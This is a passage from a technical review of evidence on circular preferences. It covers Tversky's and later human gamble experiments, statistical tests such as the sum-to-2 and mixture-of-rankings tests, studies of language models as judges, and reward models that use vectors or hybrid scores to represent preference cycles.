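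The mixture fitted best for six people, three of whom were classified as intransitive by the index. The single ranking with errors fitted best for eight. Models that allow intransitive preferences fitted best for another seven, and for the remaining nine the data did not clearly favor any model. So the mixture explains apparent circularity for some people, but not everyone's choices.

Song and colleagues applied the same test to 20 open-weight language models, using sets of five gambles from earlier human experiments. They read each model's choice probabilities directly from its output, so the results contain no sampling error, and averaged them over both answer orders. Five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the question gave 30 conditions, and a model passed a condition only if all ten triples satisfied the inequality.

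On average, the models passed 25.2 of the 30 conditions at a temperature of 0.2 and 28.1 at a temperature of 2. Song and colleagues attribute the increase to a mathematical effect, because a higher temperature pushes every probability towards 50%, and probabilities of 50% always pass. The exception was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which passed only five or six conditions at every temperature. No mixture of rankings can reproduce its averaged choices in the conditions it failed.

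Base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions, passed the sum test more often than tuned models (28.5 against 24.9) but satisfied weak stochastic transitivity less often (19.9 against 24.4). One would expect this if their choices were closer to 50%, because small majorities can easily form a cycle but can't add up to more than 2.

Answer order can also cause a failure, even after averaging over both orders. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C but chooses between A and C only by position, it picks C over A 50% of the time on average, and the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 2.5. Context can have a similar effect. In 12 of the models, adding a record of the last ten choices to each new question lowered the average number of passes from 26.4 to 16.7. Each pair came with a different history, so the choices no longer came from one fixed mixture.

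These experiments used gambles, and the studies of AI judges described earlier counted cycles without reporting the sum. Xu and colleagues recorded GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities for every pair they compared, so the same test could be run on chatbot answers without a new kind of measurement.

### Why random rankings almost guarantee a cycle

With enough answers, even a few consistent annotators are likely to produce a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues showed that a scalar reward cannot represent such a cycle. For three answers, they also generated populations by randomly choosing the share that held each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of these populations had a majority cycle.

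They then prove that the chance rises towards certainty as the number of answers grows. Suppose at least three labelers each rank n answers, independently and with every ranking equally likely. The chance of at least one majority cycle is then at least

1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The chance of at least one majority cycle grows with the number of answers. With three labelers, any three answers have the 5.6% chance of forming a cycle calculated earlier. Thirty answers can be divided into ten separate groups of three, whose results are independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44%. With 120 answers, it is at least about 90%. The true chances are higher because most triples include answers from different groups, and these can form cycles too.

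Liu and colleagues extend the result to labelers who favor some answers over others. In their Luce model, each answer has a positive weight. A labeler picks the top answer with probability proportional to its weight, then ranks the remaining answers the same way. The result still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits. Liu and colleagues also prove that as the number of answers n grows, the probability that one answer beats every other by majority falls, roughly as 1/√n for three labelers.

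#### Panels and populations

These cycles occur in the majority votes of a small panel. In the Luce model, the chance that a random labeler ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. An unlimited population of such labelers would therefore satisfy the score-difference rule exactly and have no majority cycles. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, cycles become rarer as the panel grows. In the theorem, the number of labelers stays fixed while the number of answers increases, so more and more answers have nearly equal weights and a small panel can easily get their order wrong.

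The result is still relevant to datasets that collect three or four labels per pair and treat the majority label as correct. It does not show that human preferences as a whole contain cycles.

#### Correlated preferences

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equally likely rankings can be unrealistic. Both of their models assume that labelers' rankings are independent draws and that, apart from the weights, no answers tend to be liked together. In real preferences, some answers do tend to be liked together, which can prevent cycles. For example, if the answers differ only in length, and each labeler likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, an odd number of labelers can never produce a majority cycle, however many answers there are.

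Majority preferences cannot form a cycle here because no labeler ranks the middle-length answer of any three last. Let A, B and C be the short, medium and long answers. Any labeler who prefers A to B must also prefer B to C, since B is not last, and so prefers A to C. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would need more than half of the labelers to prefer A to B and more than half to prefer C to A. Some labelers would then have to hold both preferences, which none do. The same argument rules out the reverse cycle.

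Strong agreement about quality also makes cycles less likely, since nearly everyone ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. But if annotators fall into three camps, like those in the accuracy, brevity and tone example, three answers are enough to produce a cycle, and adding more annotators from the same camps will not remove it. Cycles can therefore be more or less common in practice than under random rankings. Most preference datasets have only two to seven answers per prompt.

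### Several rankings inside one language model

The most direct search for a mixture within a single chooser is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young. They tested seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the city with the larger population, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gave people similar dilemmas. None of the tasks involved comparing chatbot answers.

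Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, with the same number of attempts in each case.

#### The test against a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues first measured how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the items by average win rate and calculated a deficit for each of the 19,600 triples. The deficit is zero if the triple meets the condition. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C only 55% of the time, the deficit is 15 percentage points.

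They compared the average deficit with the average in the simulated tables described earlier, in which each item has a single score. To generate these tables, they fitted a rising curve, without assuming its shape, that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice probability. The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task.

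Pooling different wordings or answer orders could have caused this excess, so the team repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained significant at the 5% level in all eight. The table shows its size, the observed deficit minus the average simulated deficit.

| Task | Median excess deficit across models, in percentage points | Range | Effective number of rankings | Models with an effective number of 1.00 |
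|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 2.4 | 1.1–5.8 | 1.00–3.49 | 2 of 7 |
| Moral dilemmas | 7.8 | 2.6–9.2 | 1.00–4.89 | 1 of 7 |
| City populations | 1.7 | 0.02–6.3 | 1.00–4.86 | 2 of 7 |
| Half-lives | 3.6 (six models) | 1.9–7.7 | 1.00–4.48 | 3 of 7 |

The size of the effect varies greatly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B had an excess of 0.02 points on city populations, which is statistically detectable but negligible. OLMo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, had an excess of 9.2 points on the moral dilemmas.

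#### What the test leaves open

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices, but their null hypothesis covers only noise that is independent and identically distributed across items. They call these models "random utility models", a term that usually has a wider meaning. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) explains that the classical random utility model of binary choice is equivalent to a mixture of rankings. A single ranking can also violate the strong condition if its errors are correlated, for example in a way that makes votes between similar models more decisive. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from several rankings.

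The labels are another possible cause. Each item in a pair appears under a random letter, and the model answers with a letter. The paper's pseudocode draws the letters once per pair, so each item keeps its letter through every wording and both orders. If a model favors certain letters, it will lean towards one item in a pair, and swapping the order won't cancel this. These leanings vary from pair to pair, so they can break the strong condition and even create cycles. The paper mentions a check for label effects but focuses on wording and order.

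#### Fitting the mixture

To test whether several rankings explain the choices better, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five sets of scores. In each comparison, the chooser draws set k with probability w_k. It then flips a coin with probability a_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that set of scores. Overall,

P(A over B) = Σ w_k × [a_k/2 + (1 − a_k) / (1 + e^(s_B,k − s_A,k))].

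The effective number of rankings in the table above measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is 1 if one set has all the weight and 2 if two sets share it equally. The team also fitted the model to human votes on the moral dilemmas and got 2.57, with an interval from 2.48 to 2.67.

The human votes split into three sets of scores, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second largest roughly reverses this, favoring law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The third is harder to interpret. Because the votes come from many people, the three sets could represent different groups of voters or the same people changing their minds.

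This mixture does not imply a majority cycle. If voters applied the three rankings without error, the majority preference on every pair would match the ranking with 59% of the weight. Without such errors, a mixture can produce a majority cycle only if no ranking has more than half the weight.

The fitted counts for language models are less certain. DeepSeek-R1 14B reached 4.89 on the dilemmas and OLMo 3 7B reached 4.86 on city populations, both close to the team's limit of five. In simulations with known answers, the method worked well for up to four sets of scores but less well for five. Another four of the 28 language-model fits failed the convergence checks.

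#### Does the mixture explain the violations?

In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture gave essentially all the weight to one set of scores. The test against a single ranking still found an excess deficit in all eight, ranging from 1.1 to 7.7 points. The largest, for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, was among the five largest in the experiment. The mixture therefore doesn't explain these violations, which could come from correlated errors, label preferences or circular preferences.

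The factual tasks show that several fitted rankings don't necessarily represent several sets of values. Only one order of cities by population is correct, but four of the seven models had an effective number above 2. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning the model is repeatedly wrong about particular items in more than one way.

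The best evidence for the mixture comes from predicting new comparisons. The team held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, removing every comparison between the two items in each held-out pair so the model could not memorize the result. The mixture matched or beat a single set of Bradley–Terry scores in most cases, and random leanings towards labels could not have helped it do so. The improvement was greatest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Several models had an effective number of rankings of about 3 or more on jokes and city populations too, so a high number does not by itself mean that the extra rankings improve predictions.

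The sum-to-2 test would give more direct evidence. Bradley–Terry choices and coin flips are mixtures of rankings, so the fitted model cannot produce a sum above 2. The paper gives one circular triple, in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. It does not report how many triples exceed the limit, although the data contain repeated verdicts on all three pairs of every triple. If any sum within a single wording and order exceeded 2 by more than sampling error, adding more rankings to the mixture could not explain it.

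## Evidence for a single chooser with circular preferences

The strongest claim about intransitivity is that a single chooser can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time. To show this, a researcher needs one person or AI judge to answer the same question about all three pairs on one occasion, and the cycle must recur in the same direction when the comparisons are repeated. Testing one chooser rules out the Condorcet paradox, in which a cycle comes from combining different people's preferences. Repetition guards against chance, and a single occasion prevents changes of mind from creating a cycle. Asking the same question excludes cycles like those built from UltraFeedback, where researchers switched from honesty to helpfulness between pairs.

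A single chooser may still be asked a broad question, such as which answer is better overall. They must then weigh several features, and how they weigh them can make their preferences circular.

### How one rule can produce a cycle

Suppose a judge cares most about accuracy but treats accuracy scores one point apart as equal, and in that case picks the clearer answer.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
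|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 5 |

A is one point less accurate than B, but the judge ignores a gap that small and prefers A because it is clearer. B beats C in the same way. A is two points less accurate than C, a gap the judge does count, so C beats A. The judge makes no mistakes, so the cycle recurs every time. Each of the three preferences has a probability of 1, so the probabilities sum to 3, while no mixture of rankings can give a sum above 2. If the judge made a mistake on one comparison in five, the sum would be 2.4, still above that limit.

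Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder, and it can be sensible. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who hires the more experienced applicant when two applicants' IQ scores differ by three points or less, because the test is not precise enough to separate them. Under this rule the deciding feature depends on the pair, whereas in a mixture of rankings it changes at random from one comparison to the next.

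A chooser who ignores nothing can also produce cycles. Tversky analyses a chooser who compares two options feature by feature, turns each gap into an advantage, and adds up the advantages. He proves that with three or more features, such a chooser is always transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the gap. If a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one, for example, the choices can form a cycle.

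| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A's two-point lead over B on accuracy counts 4, and B's one-point leads on the other features count 1 each, so A wins. In the same way, B beats C because of its lead on clarity, and C beats A because of its lead on completeness. A judge who simply added the scores would rate all three answers equal, at three points each. A judge who sees two answers side by side, rather than scoring each one separately, can compare them feature by feature.

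### Tversky's experiments

Tversky designed five gambles to trigger the threshold rule. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later one added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for the first gamble to $1.83 for the last. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by prize and between distant ones by chance.

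Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices already leaned toward a circular pattern. To qualify, a student had to choose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, and the better chance of winning when comparing the first gamble with the last. Someone choosing by coin flip would qualify about 16% of the time. The eight students returned for five weekly sessions and judged every pair 20 times in total, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

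The first participant's choices follow the predicted pattern closely:

| Distance between the two gambles | How often the participant chose the larger prize |
|---|---|
| One step | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| Two steps | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| Three steps | 45%, 40% |
| Four steps | 15% |

Six of the eight selected participants had majority preferences that formed a cycle, always in the predicted direction. Tversky's significance test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. Because he had selected the eight from an original 18, the result is better read as six of 18 than as an estimate that three quarters of people have circular preferences. Tversky did not claim a general rate, since he was testing whether reliable cycles could be produced at all.

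Tversky's second experiment more closely resembles judging answers. Students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and tailored the profiles to the size of the gap each had seemed to ignore. He treated the majority of a student's three choices on each pair as that student's preference. On average, 30.7% of triples were circular, compared with 25% expected from coin flips. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, and the best-fitting probabilities without a majority cycle predicted 19.9%. However, the instructions said that intellectual ability was the most important factor and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to suggesting the threshold rule.

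The results also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 new students, 13 met the selection criterion with the original gambles, six when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and eight when the steps in prize were smaller.

### The reanalyses

Tversky compared his test statistics with the ordinary chi-square distribution, which does not apply when the best-fitting transitive probabilities put some pairs at exactly 50%. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) worked out a proper test in *Statistical issues in measurement*. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reports that only one of Tversky's violations remained significant in Iverson and Falmagne's reanalysis. Two of his five significant results had barely passed his own test, with statistics of 7.84 and 6.02 against thresholds of 7.81 and 5.99.

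In 2005, Iverson, Myung and Karabatsos used Bayesian methods to compare several models of the same data. The comparison favored Tversky's account, contrary to Iverson's earlier conclusion. Regenwetter's team objects that none of the models was a mixture of rankings.

When the team tested that mixture on Tversky's eight participants, six had at least one triple whose preferences summed to more than 2. The participant in the table had six such triples out of ten, with sums of up to 2.15, but sampling error could explain the excess (p = 0.34). Only the third participant's excess was significant (p = 0.01). This person chose the first gamble over the fourth 60% of the time, the fourth over the fifth every time, and the fifth over the first 75% of the time, for a sum of 2.35.

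The team then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without preselecting them. Each student judged every pair 20 times in each of three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's, with prizes adjusted for inflation to 2007, another had gambles with equal average winnings, and the third had prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Only two of the 54 tests rejected the mixture, fewer than the 2.7 false alarms expected at the 5% level.

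However, both rejections came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. If they were independent false alarms, the chance that any of the 18 students would fail both money sets at that level would be about 0.2%. This student is therefore a better candidate for circular preferences than the overall count suggests. Counting recorded cycles would not have identified the student, who produced 46 cycles in 200 triples in the equal-winnings set. Another student, whose choices fit a mixture of rankings, produced 55, and random choices would produce 50 on average.

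The paper reports that its test rejects the mixture 77% of the time when the mixture is false. This figure is an average over 1,000 randomly drawn sets of probabilities, so it is a poor guide to the test's power against a mild cycle like the one in the table. The animal data also fit the paper's conclusion less well. The mixture failed for four of 12 gray jays in an earlier study, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

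### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming". He accepts both the reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne and the point that a majority cycle does not prove that one person is intransitive. But he objects that the sum test uses only the choice rate for each pair and discards information about which choices occurred together.

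In one of Birnbaum's invented examples, a person judges three pairs in each of 200 rounds, preferring A to B 79.5% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 59.5%. These rates sum to 1.99, which a mixture of rankings can produce. But the person chooses the full cycle in 71 rounds, compared with about 55 expected if the three choices were independent. Birnbaum's preferred model fits the data almost perfectly. It assumes that the person's true preferences were circular in 66% of rounds and followed the ranking A, C, B in the rest, with errors in about 20% of choices. The best version without circular preferences fits far worse.

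The true-and-error model assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a short session, so if they answer the same question differently in that session, one of the answers is an error. Under this model, a person who contradicts their earlier choice 18% of the time has an error rate of 10%. Regenwetter's approach instead treats every choice as a fresh draw from the person's rankings, even when the choices are only a few minutes apart. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) defends that assumption and argues that Birnbaum's tests of it have unknown error rates.

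Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, adds that the sum test can also indicate circular preferences where there are none. Suppose a person has a single ranking, A above B above C, and makes errors on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. That person chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time. These rates sum to 2.1 even though the person's preferences are not circular.

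Requiring a majority cycle as well as a sum above 2 solves this problem. Errors on fewer than half of choices pull each majority towards 50% without reversing it. If a mixture of rankings produces a majority cycle with a sum of at most 2, errors can therefore only lower the sum. Tversky's third participant met both conditions.

#### The best human evidence so far

Birnbaum's 2021 experiment comes closest to the definition of circular preferences. It used a design by Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in which each gamble has three equally likely prizes. One triple is:

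- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10 whatever happens
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

If a person plays two of these gambles independently, X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Someone who follows the single rule of picking the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

In the original study, 100 people judged each pair twice. Birnbaum's 2020 reanalysis estimated that 11% of preference patterns were cycles in the predicted direction and 18% were cycles in the opposite direction. Because so many cycles ran in the opposite direction, the rule that inspired the gambles cannot be the main cause. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, accepts the true-and-error model as a coherent way to test transitivity but notes that others dispute whether it is the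 best one.

In the 2021 experiment, 22 people each judged every pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time, while most made choices consistent with transitivity. Fourteen seemed to change their real preferences between sessions. The result depends on the true-and-error model, but the experiment included the repeats within each session that a test of stable cycles needs.

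Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of Tversky's explanation and found that few people's choices between gambles fit any version of the threshold rule. Birnbaum and Regenwetter's team agree that Tversky's data are weak evidence and that a majority cycle alone proves little. Regenwetter's team also concedes that transitivity cannot be tested separately when people must choose and have no option to say they are indifferent. If the mixture model fails, the reason could be that the person had no preference on some pairs.

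### Gambles put to Llama models

Before their 2026 study of 20 language models, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober ran a similar test on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3: five base models and their chat or instruct versions. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) used three sets of gambles based on Tversky's and two from a later human study.

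Each model judged every pair in both orders, ten times per order, and had to answer with a single token. The six question formats combined two ways of writing the chance of winning (a fraction or a percentage) with three ways of writing the prize (a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign). This produced 60,000 choices across 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format.

For each combination, they used Bayes factors to compare two models, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. They counted a failure when the unrestricted model predicted the choices more than about three times as well. Weak stochastic transitivity failed once in 300 tests, and the mixture failed ten times. The table shows the 11 failures by format.

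| Chance of winning | Bare number | With "dollars" | With a dollar sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Percentage | 1 | 1 | 6 |

All the failures came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers suspect that tuning caused the failures but cannot confirm it. Another reason base models passed may be that their choices were closer to 50%, as the 2026 study suggests.

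A mixture of rankings failed more often than weak stochastic transitivity, but it was the better-supported condition for most models. This is partly because only 5% of all possible tables of choice probabilities for five gambles fit a mixture of rankings, while 12% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. When a model's choices clearly satisfy both conditions, the stricter one gets the higher Bayes factor because its prediction is more specific.

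Most of the failures are weak evidence of circular preferences. In nine of the ten combinations where the mixture failed, weak stochastic transitivity did not, so there was no clear majority cycle. Position bias can produce this pattern even when researchers pool both answer orders. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct failed both tests at once, on one gamble set written with percentages and dollar signs. A stable preference between gambles should also not depend on how the prize is written, but no gamble set produced failures in more than three of the six formats.

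The low failure rate also doesn't prove consistency, because 20 choices per pair reveal only large violations. In the 2026 study, which used exact probabilities, the mixture failed more often. The published list of ten random seeds for the Llama study contains one number twice, so one run in each order probably duplicates another. The second "Tversky" set, as printed, differs from his. Its last two gambles have a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than the third, which removes the trade-off the design depends on.

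A language model has an advantage over people in such experiments. Each query started with no memory of earlier choices, so the dispute over whether a person's choices are independent does not apply in the same way. Combining verdicts across pairs therefore cannot reveal a lasting state of mind that the choice probabilities miss.

#### What the gambles say about judging answers

The study shows that the repeated design is cheap to run on a language model and that these models seldom showed strong violations on gambles. It does not measure how often violations occur when models judge answers. A gamble has two features, both printed as numbers, while a judge has to find the features of an answer and decide how much each matters. That could make switching between features more common, or it could lead the judge to form one overall impression of each answer, which would prevent cycles. The models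 also could not reason before choosing, and in the experiments described earlier, writing out their reasoning made AI judges' preferences among answers more circular.

### Designs that would test chatbot answers

Following Tversky's method, a researcher could write several versions of an answer to one prompt, each slightly more accurate and slightly less clear than the one before. If the judge uses a threshold rule, it should prefer the clearer of two neighbouring versions but the more accurate of the first and last. Because the researcher predicts the direction of the cycle in advance, they don't need to search many triples for a circular one.

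An AI judge would then compare all three pairs with the same instructions, in both answer orders and in a new conversation each time. The majorities would have to form the predicted cycle in each order separately, and the three majority rates, averaged over the two orders, would have to sum to more than 2. If all three observed majorities are 80%, about ten verdicts per pair are enough to show a sum above 2 in a one-sided test at the 5% level, but a reliable experiment would need more.

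People need a different schedule, such as Birnbaum's, which shows each pair twice in a session with other comparisons in between. Run over several sessions, this design would separate errors from changes of mind. Memory is a greater problem here than with gambles, because a person may recognise a distinctive answer and repeat an earlier verdict, which would make an accidental cycle look stable.

None of the studies of chatbot answers described earlier provides evidence that meets the full definition. Xu and colleagues come closest, but they did not test whether the few cycles that were independent of position would recur. Gupta and Kumar do not report swapping the answers' positions, and Chawla and colleagues collected repeated verdicts, but not on chatbot answers. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared only two answers to each question, so no cycle could appear.

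## Whether models that allow cycles predict new comparisons better

Researchers can look for stable cycles without repeating any comparison by checking how well a model predicts verdicts left out of its training data. If people or AI judges have stable circular preferences, the same cycles will appear in those verdicts, and a model that can represent cycles should predict them better than one that gives each answer a single score. Cycles caused by chance will not reappear, so a model that fits them should predict slightly worse than the single-score model.

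Better predictions from a model that allows cycles don't show whether individual people have circular preferences, because a majority cycle that comes from mixing people with different rankings is just as stable. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out stable cycles either, because a reward model has to evaluate answers it has never seen from their text alone and could miss cycles that follow no pattern it can learn.

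Any gain from allowing cycles should also be small. When three verdicts form a cycle, any ranking of the three answers contradicts at least one of them. On prompts with three answers each, a model that predicted every verdict would therefore be more accurate than the best ranking by one third of the cycle rate. The AI-judge rates that can be expressed as a share of triples range from 0.25% to 5.7%, which would allow a gain of 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points even if every recorded cycle were a stable preference.

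### Vectors instead of scores

Models that allow cycles usually give each answer a vector, meaning a list of numbers, instead of one score. In the simplest version, answer A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, answer B has b₁ and b₂, and the log-odds of choosing A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the two choice probabilities always add to one and the order of the answers makes no difference.

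If each vector is drawn as an arrow from a central point, the formula equals the product of the two lengths times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. An answer therefore beats every other answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle behave like rock, paper and scissors:

| Answer | Vector | Beats | Log-odds | Choice probability |
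|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | B | 0.866 | 70.4% |
| B | (−0.5, 0.866) | C | 0.866 | 70.4% |
| C | (−0.5, −0.866) | A | 0.866 | 70.4% |

The three probabilities add up to 2.11, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. Longer arrows would make each preference stronger.

Bradley–Terry is a special case. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, a difference between two scores. If the second numbers vary but are all positive, the log-odds can be written as

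a₂b₂ × (a₁/a₂ − b₁/b₂).

The ratio a₁/a₂ then works as a score, and a₂b₂ is a positive multiplier that depends on the pair. As with the multipliers for related models on Arena, the score-difference rule can fail, but majority cycles cannot occur. A vector model can therefore predict better than Bradley–Terry even when the data contain no cycles. Cycles appear only when the arrows point in directions that surround the centre.

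For longer vectors, the model adds up one such product for each pair of numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough numbers can reproduce any table of log-odds. Evidence of cycles therefore has to come from predictions of new verdicts, not from a close fit to the training verdicts.

In the General Preference Model, a language model reads the prompt and one answer and outputs a vector for the answer, scaled to length one. A separate component reads only the prompt and sets a weight for each pair of numbers in the vector. The network processes each answer once, however many comparisons follow. Models that read two answers together can also represent cycles, but they must process every pair of answers, and their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers.

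### Results on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues first tested the model on the four sets of cycles they had built from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion between pairs. The vector model predicted 100% of the choices in every set. A Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2B, predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score, so it can get at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle right, or 66.7%. Three of its four results are close to that limit, though the paper describes the results as equivalent to random guessing.

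The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the model would predict new comparisons. The test prompts came from the training set, and only the pairs were new. In a set made up entirely of cycles, two verdicts on a triple determine the third, so if A beats B and B beats C, then C must beat A. A model could learn this rule and get every held-out pair right, but the rule would usually be wrong on ordinary answers.

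### Results on ordinary reward benchmarks

RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Zhang and colleagues trained vector models and Bradley–Terry models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. With Gemma 2B as the base, the best vector model averaged 82.3% on RewardBench and the Bradley–Terry model averaged 74.9%. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 91.9% and 90.6%.

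The 7.4-point gain with Gemma is far larger than the 1.9 points that cycles could account for, and on this benchmark cycles could not account for any of it. Each item has one preferred and one rejected answer, so the test has no triples, and some assignment of single scores would get every item right. The vector model must have learned better from the training data for another reason, such as its fixed-length vectors or prompt-dependent weights.

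Much of the gain also disappeared when Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both kinds of model on the Skywork pairs in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Their Bradley–Terry model with Gemma scored 4.9 points higher than Zhang's.

| Base model and team | Bradley–Terry | Vector, two numbers | Vector, four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
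| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

The largest change was on the benchmark's chat questions. Zhang's Bradley–Terry model got 67.3% of these right and Huang's got 81.6%, more than any of the four vector models in Zhang's main comparison. The original gap therefore came more from Zhang's weak baseline than from what vectors can represent.

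Extra parameters do not explain the remaining gain either. The base model has two billion parameters, so a few more output numbers add a negligible amount, and longer vectors did not steadily improve the results. With two, four, six and eight numbers, Zhang's Gemma models scored 80.3%, 80.4%, 82.3% and 81.0%. Across 16 variants that differed in vector length, scaling and prompt weights, scores ranged from 80.2% to 82.3%. Design choices unrelated to cycles can thus change the score by about two points, more than the gap in the retrained comparison.

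### Separating a score from a circular part

Huang and colleagues argue that a vector model has trouble representing a common situation, in which several mediocre answers form a cycle and one excellent answer beats them all. A model with two numbers per answer cannot represent it, because the vectors of the answers in the cycle surround the origin, so any other vector loses to at least one of them. Four numbers per answer are enough, but part of each vector must then serve as a score.

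Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each answer both a score r and a vector. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

(r_A − r_B) + (the vector product of A and B).

The score can lift one answer above a whole cycle, and the vector part can represent the cycle underneath it.

To test this, they took UltraFeedback prompts with four answers, built a cycle among three of them in the same way as Zhang's team, and chose a fourth answer that beat the others on every criterion used. Three of the six pairs on each prompt involve the best answer, and the other three form the cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the best answer, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy than a vector model with four numbers, while a vector model with two numbers never learned the cycle. The experiment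 didn't include a Bradley–Terry model, which could have predicted at most five of the six pairs correctly, or 83%.

The results on realistic data are much closer. In most of RewardBench 2, a model picks the correct answer from four, and Huang and colleagues average the model's accuracy over six domains.

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vector, two numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% |
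| Vector, four numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Score plus vector of two numbers | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Score plus vector of four numbers | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The plain vector models did no better than Bradley–Terry overall. The hybrid did better by 0.6 to 1.7 points, but each figure appears to come from a single training run. Removing a single component, such as the prompt weights or the fixed vector length, changed the hybrid's average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. The benchmark can also be solved without cycles, since a single score per answer can rank the correct answer above the three wrong ones.

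#### Ties

The Ties domain has questions with several equally valid answers, which a model should rate above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one valid answer over another. Huang and colleagues present the hybrid's lead in this domain as evidence that it can handle preferences that a strict ranking cannot. The scores are all consistent with a set of 102 items, in which case the hybrid got only two more items right than Bradley–Terry with Gemma and one more with Llama.

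Even if a model that allows cycles predicted ties much better, that would not be evidence of cycles, because a model that gives each answer a single score can represent a tie by giving two answers the same score. A model can also improve its predictions by estimating how often people will declare a tie, which has no bearing on which answer wins when people do choose. The gain from the correction that Bakshi and colleagues fitted to Arena votes came mainly from estimating how often ties occur.

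#### Whether the circular part is circular

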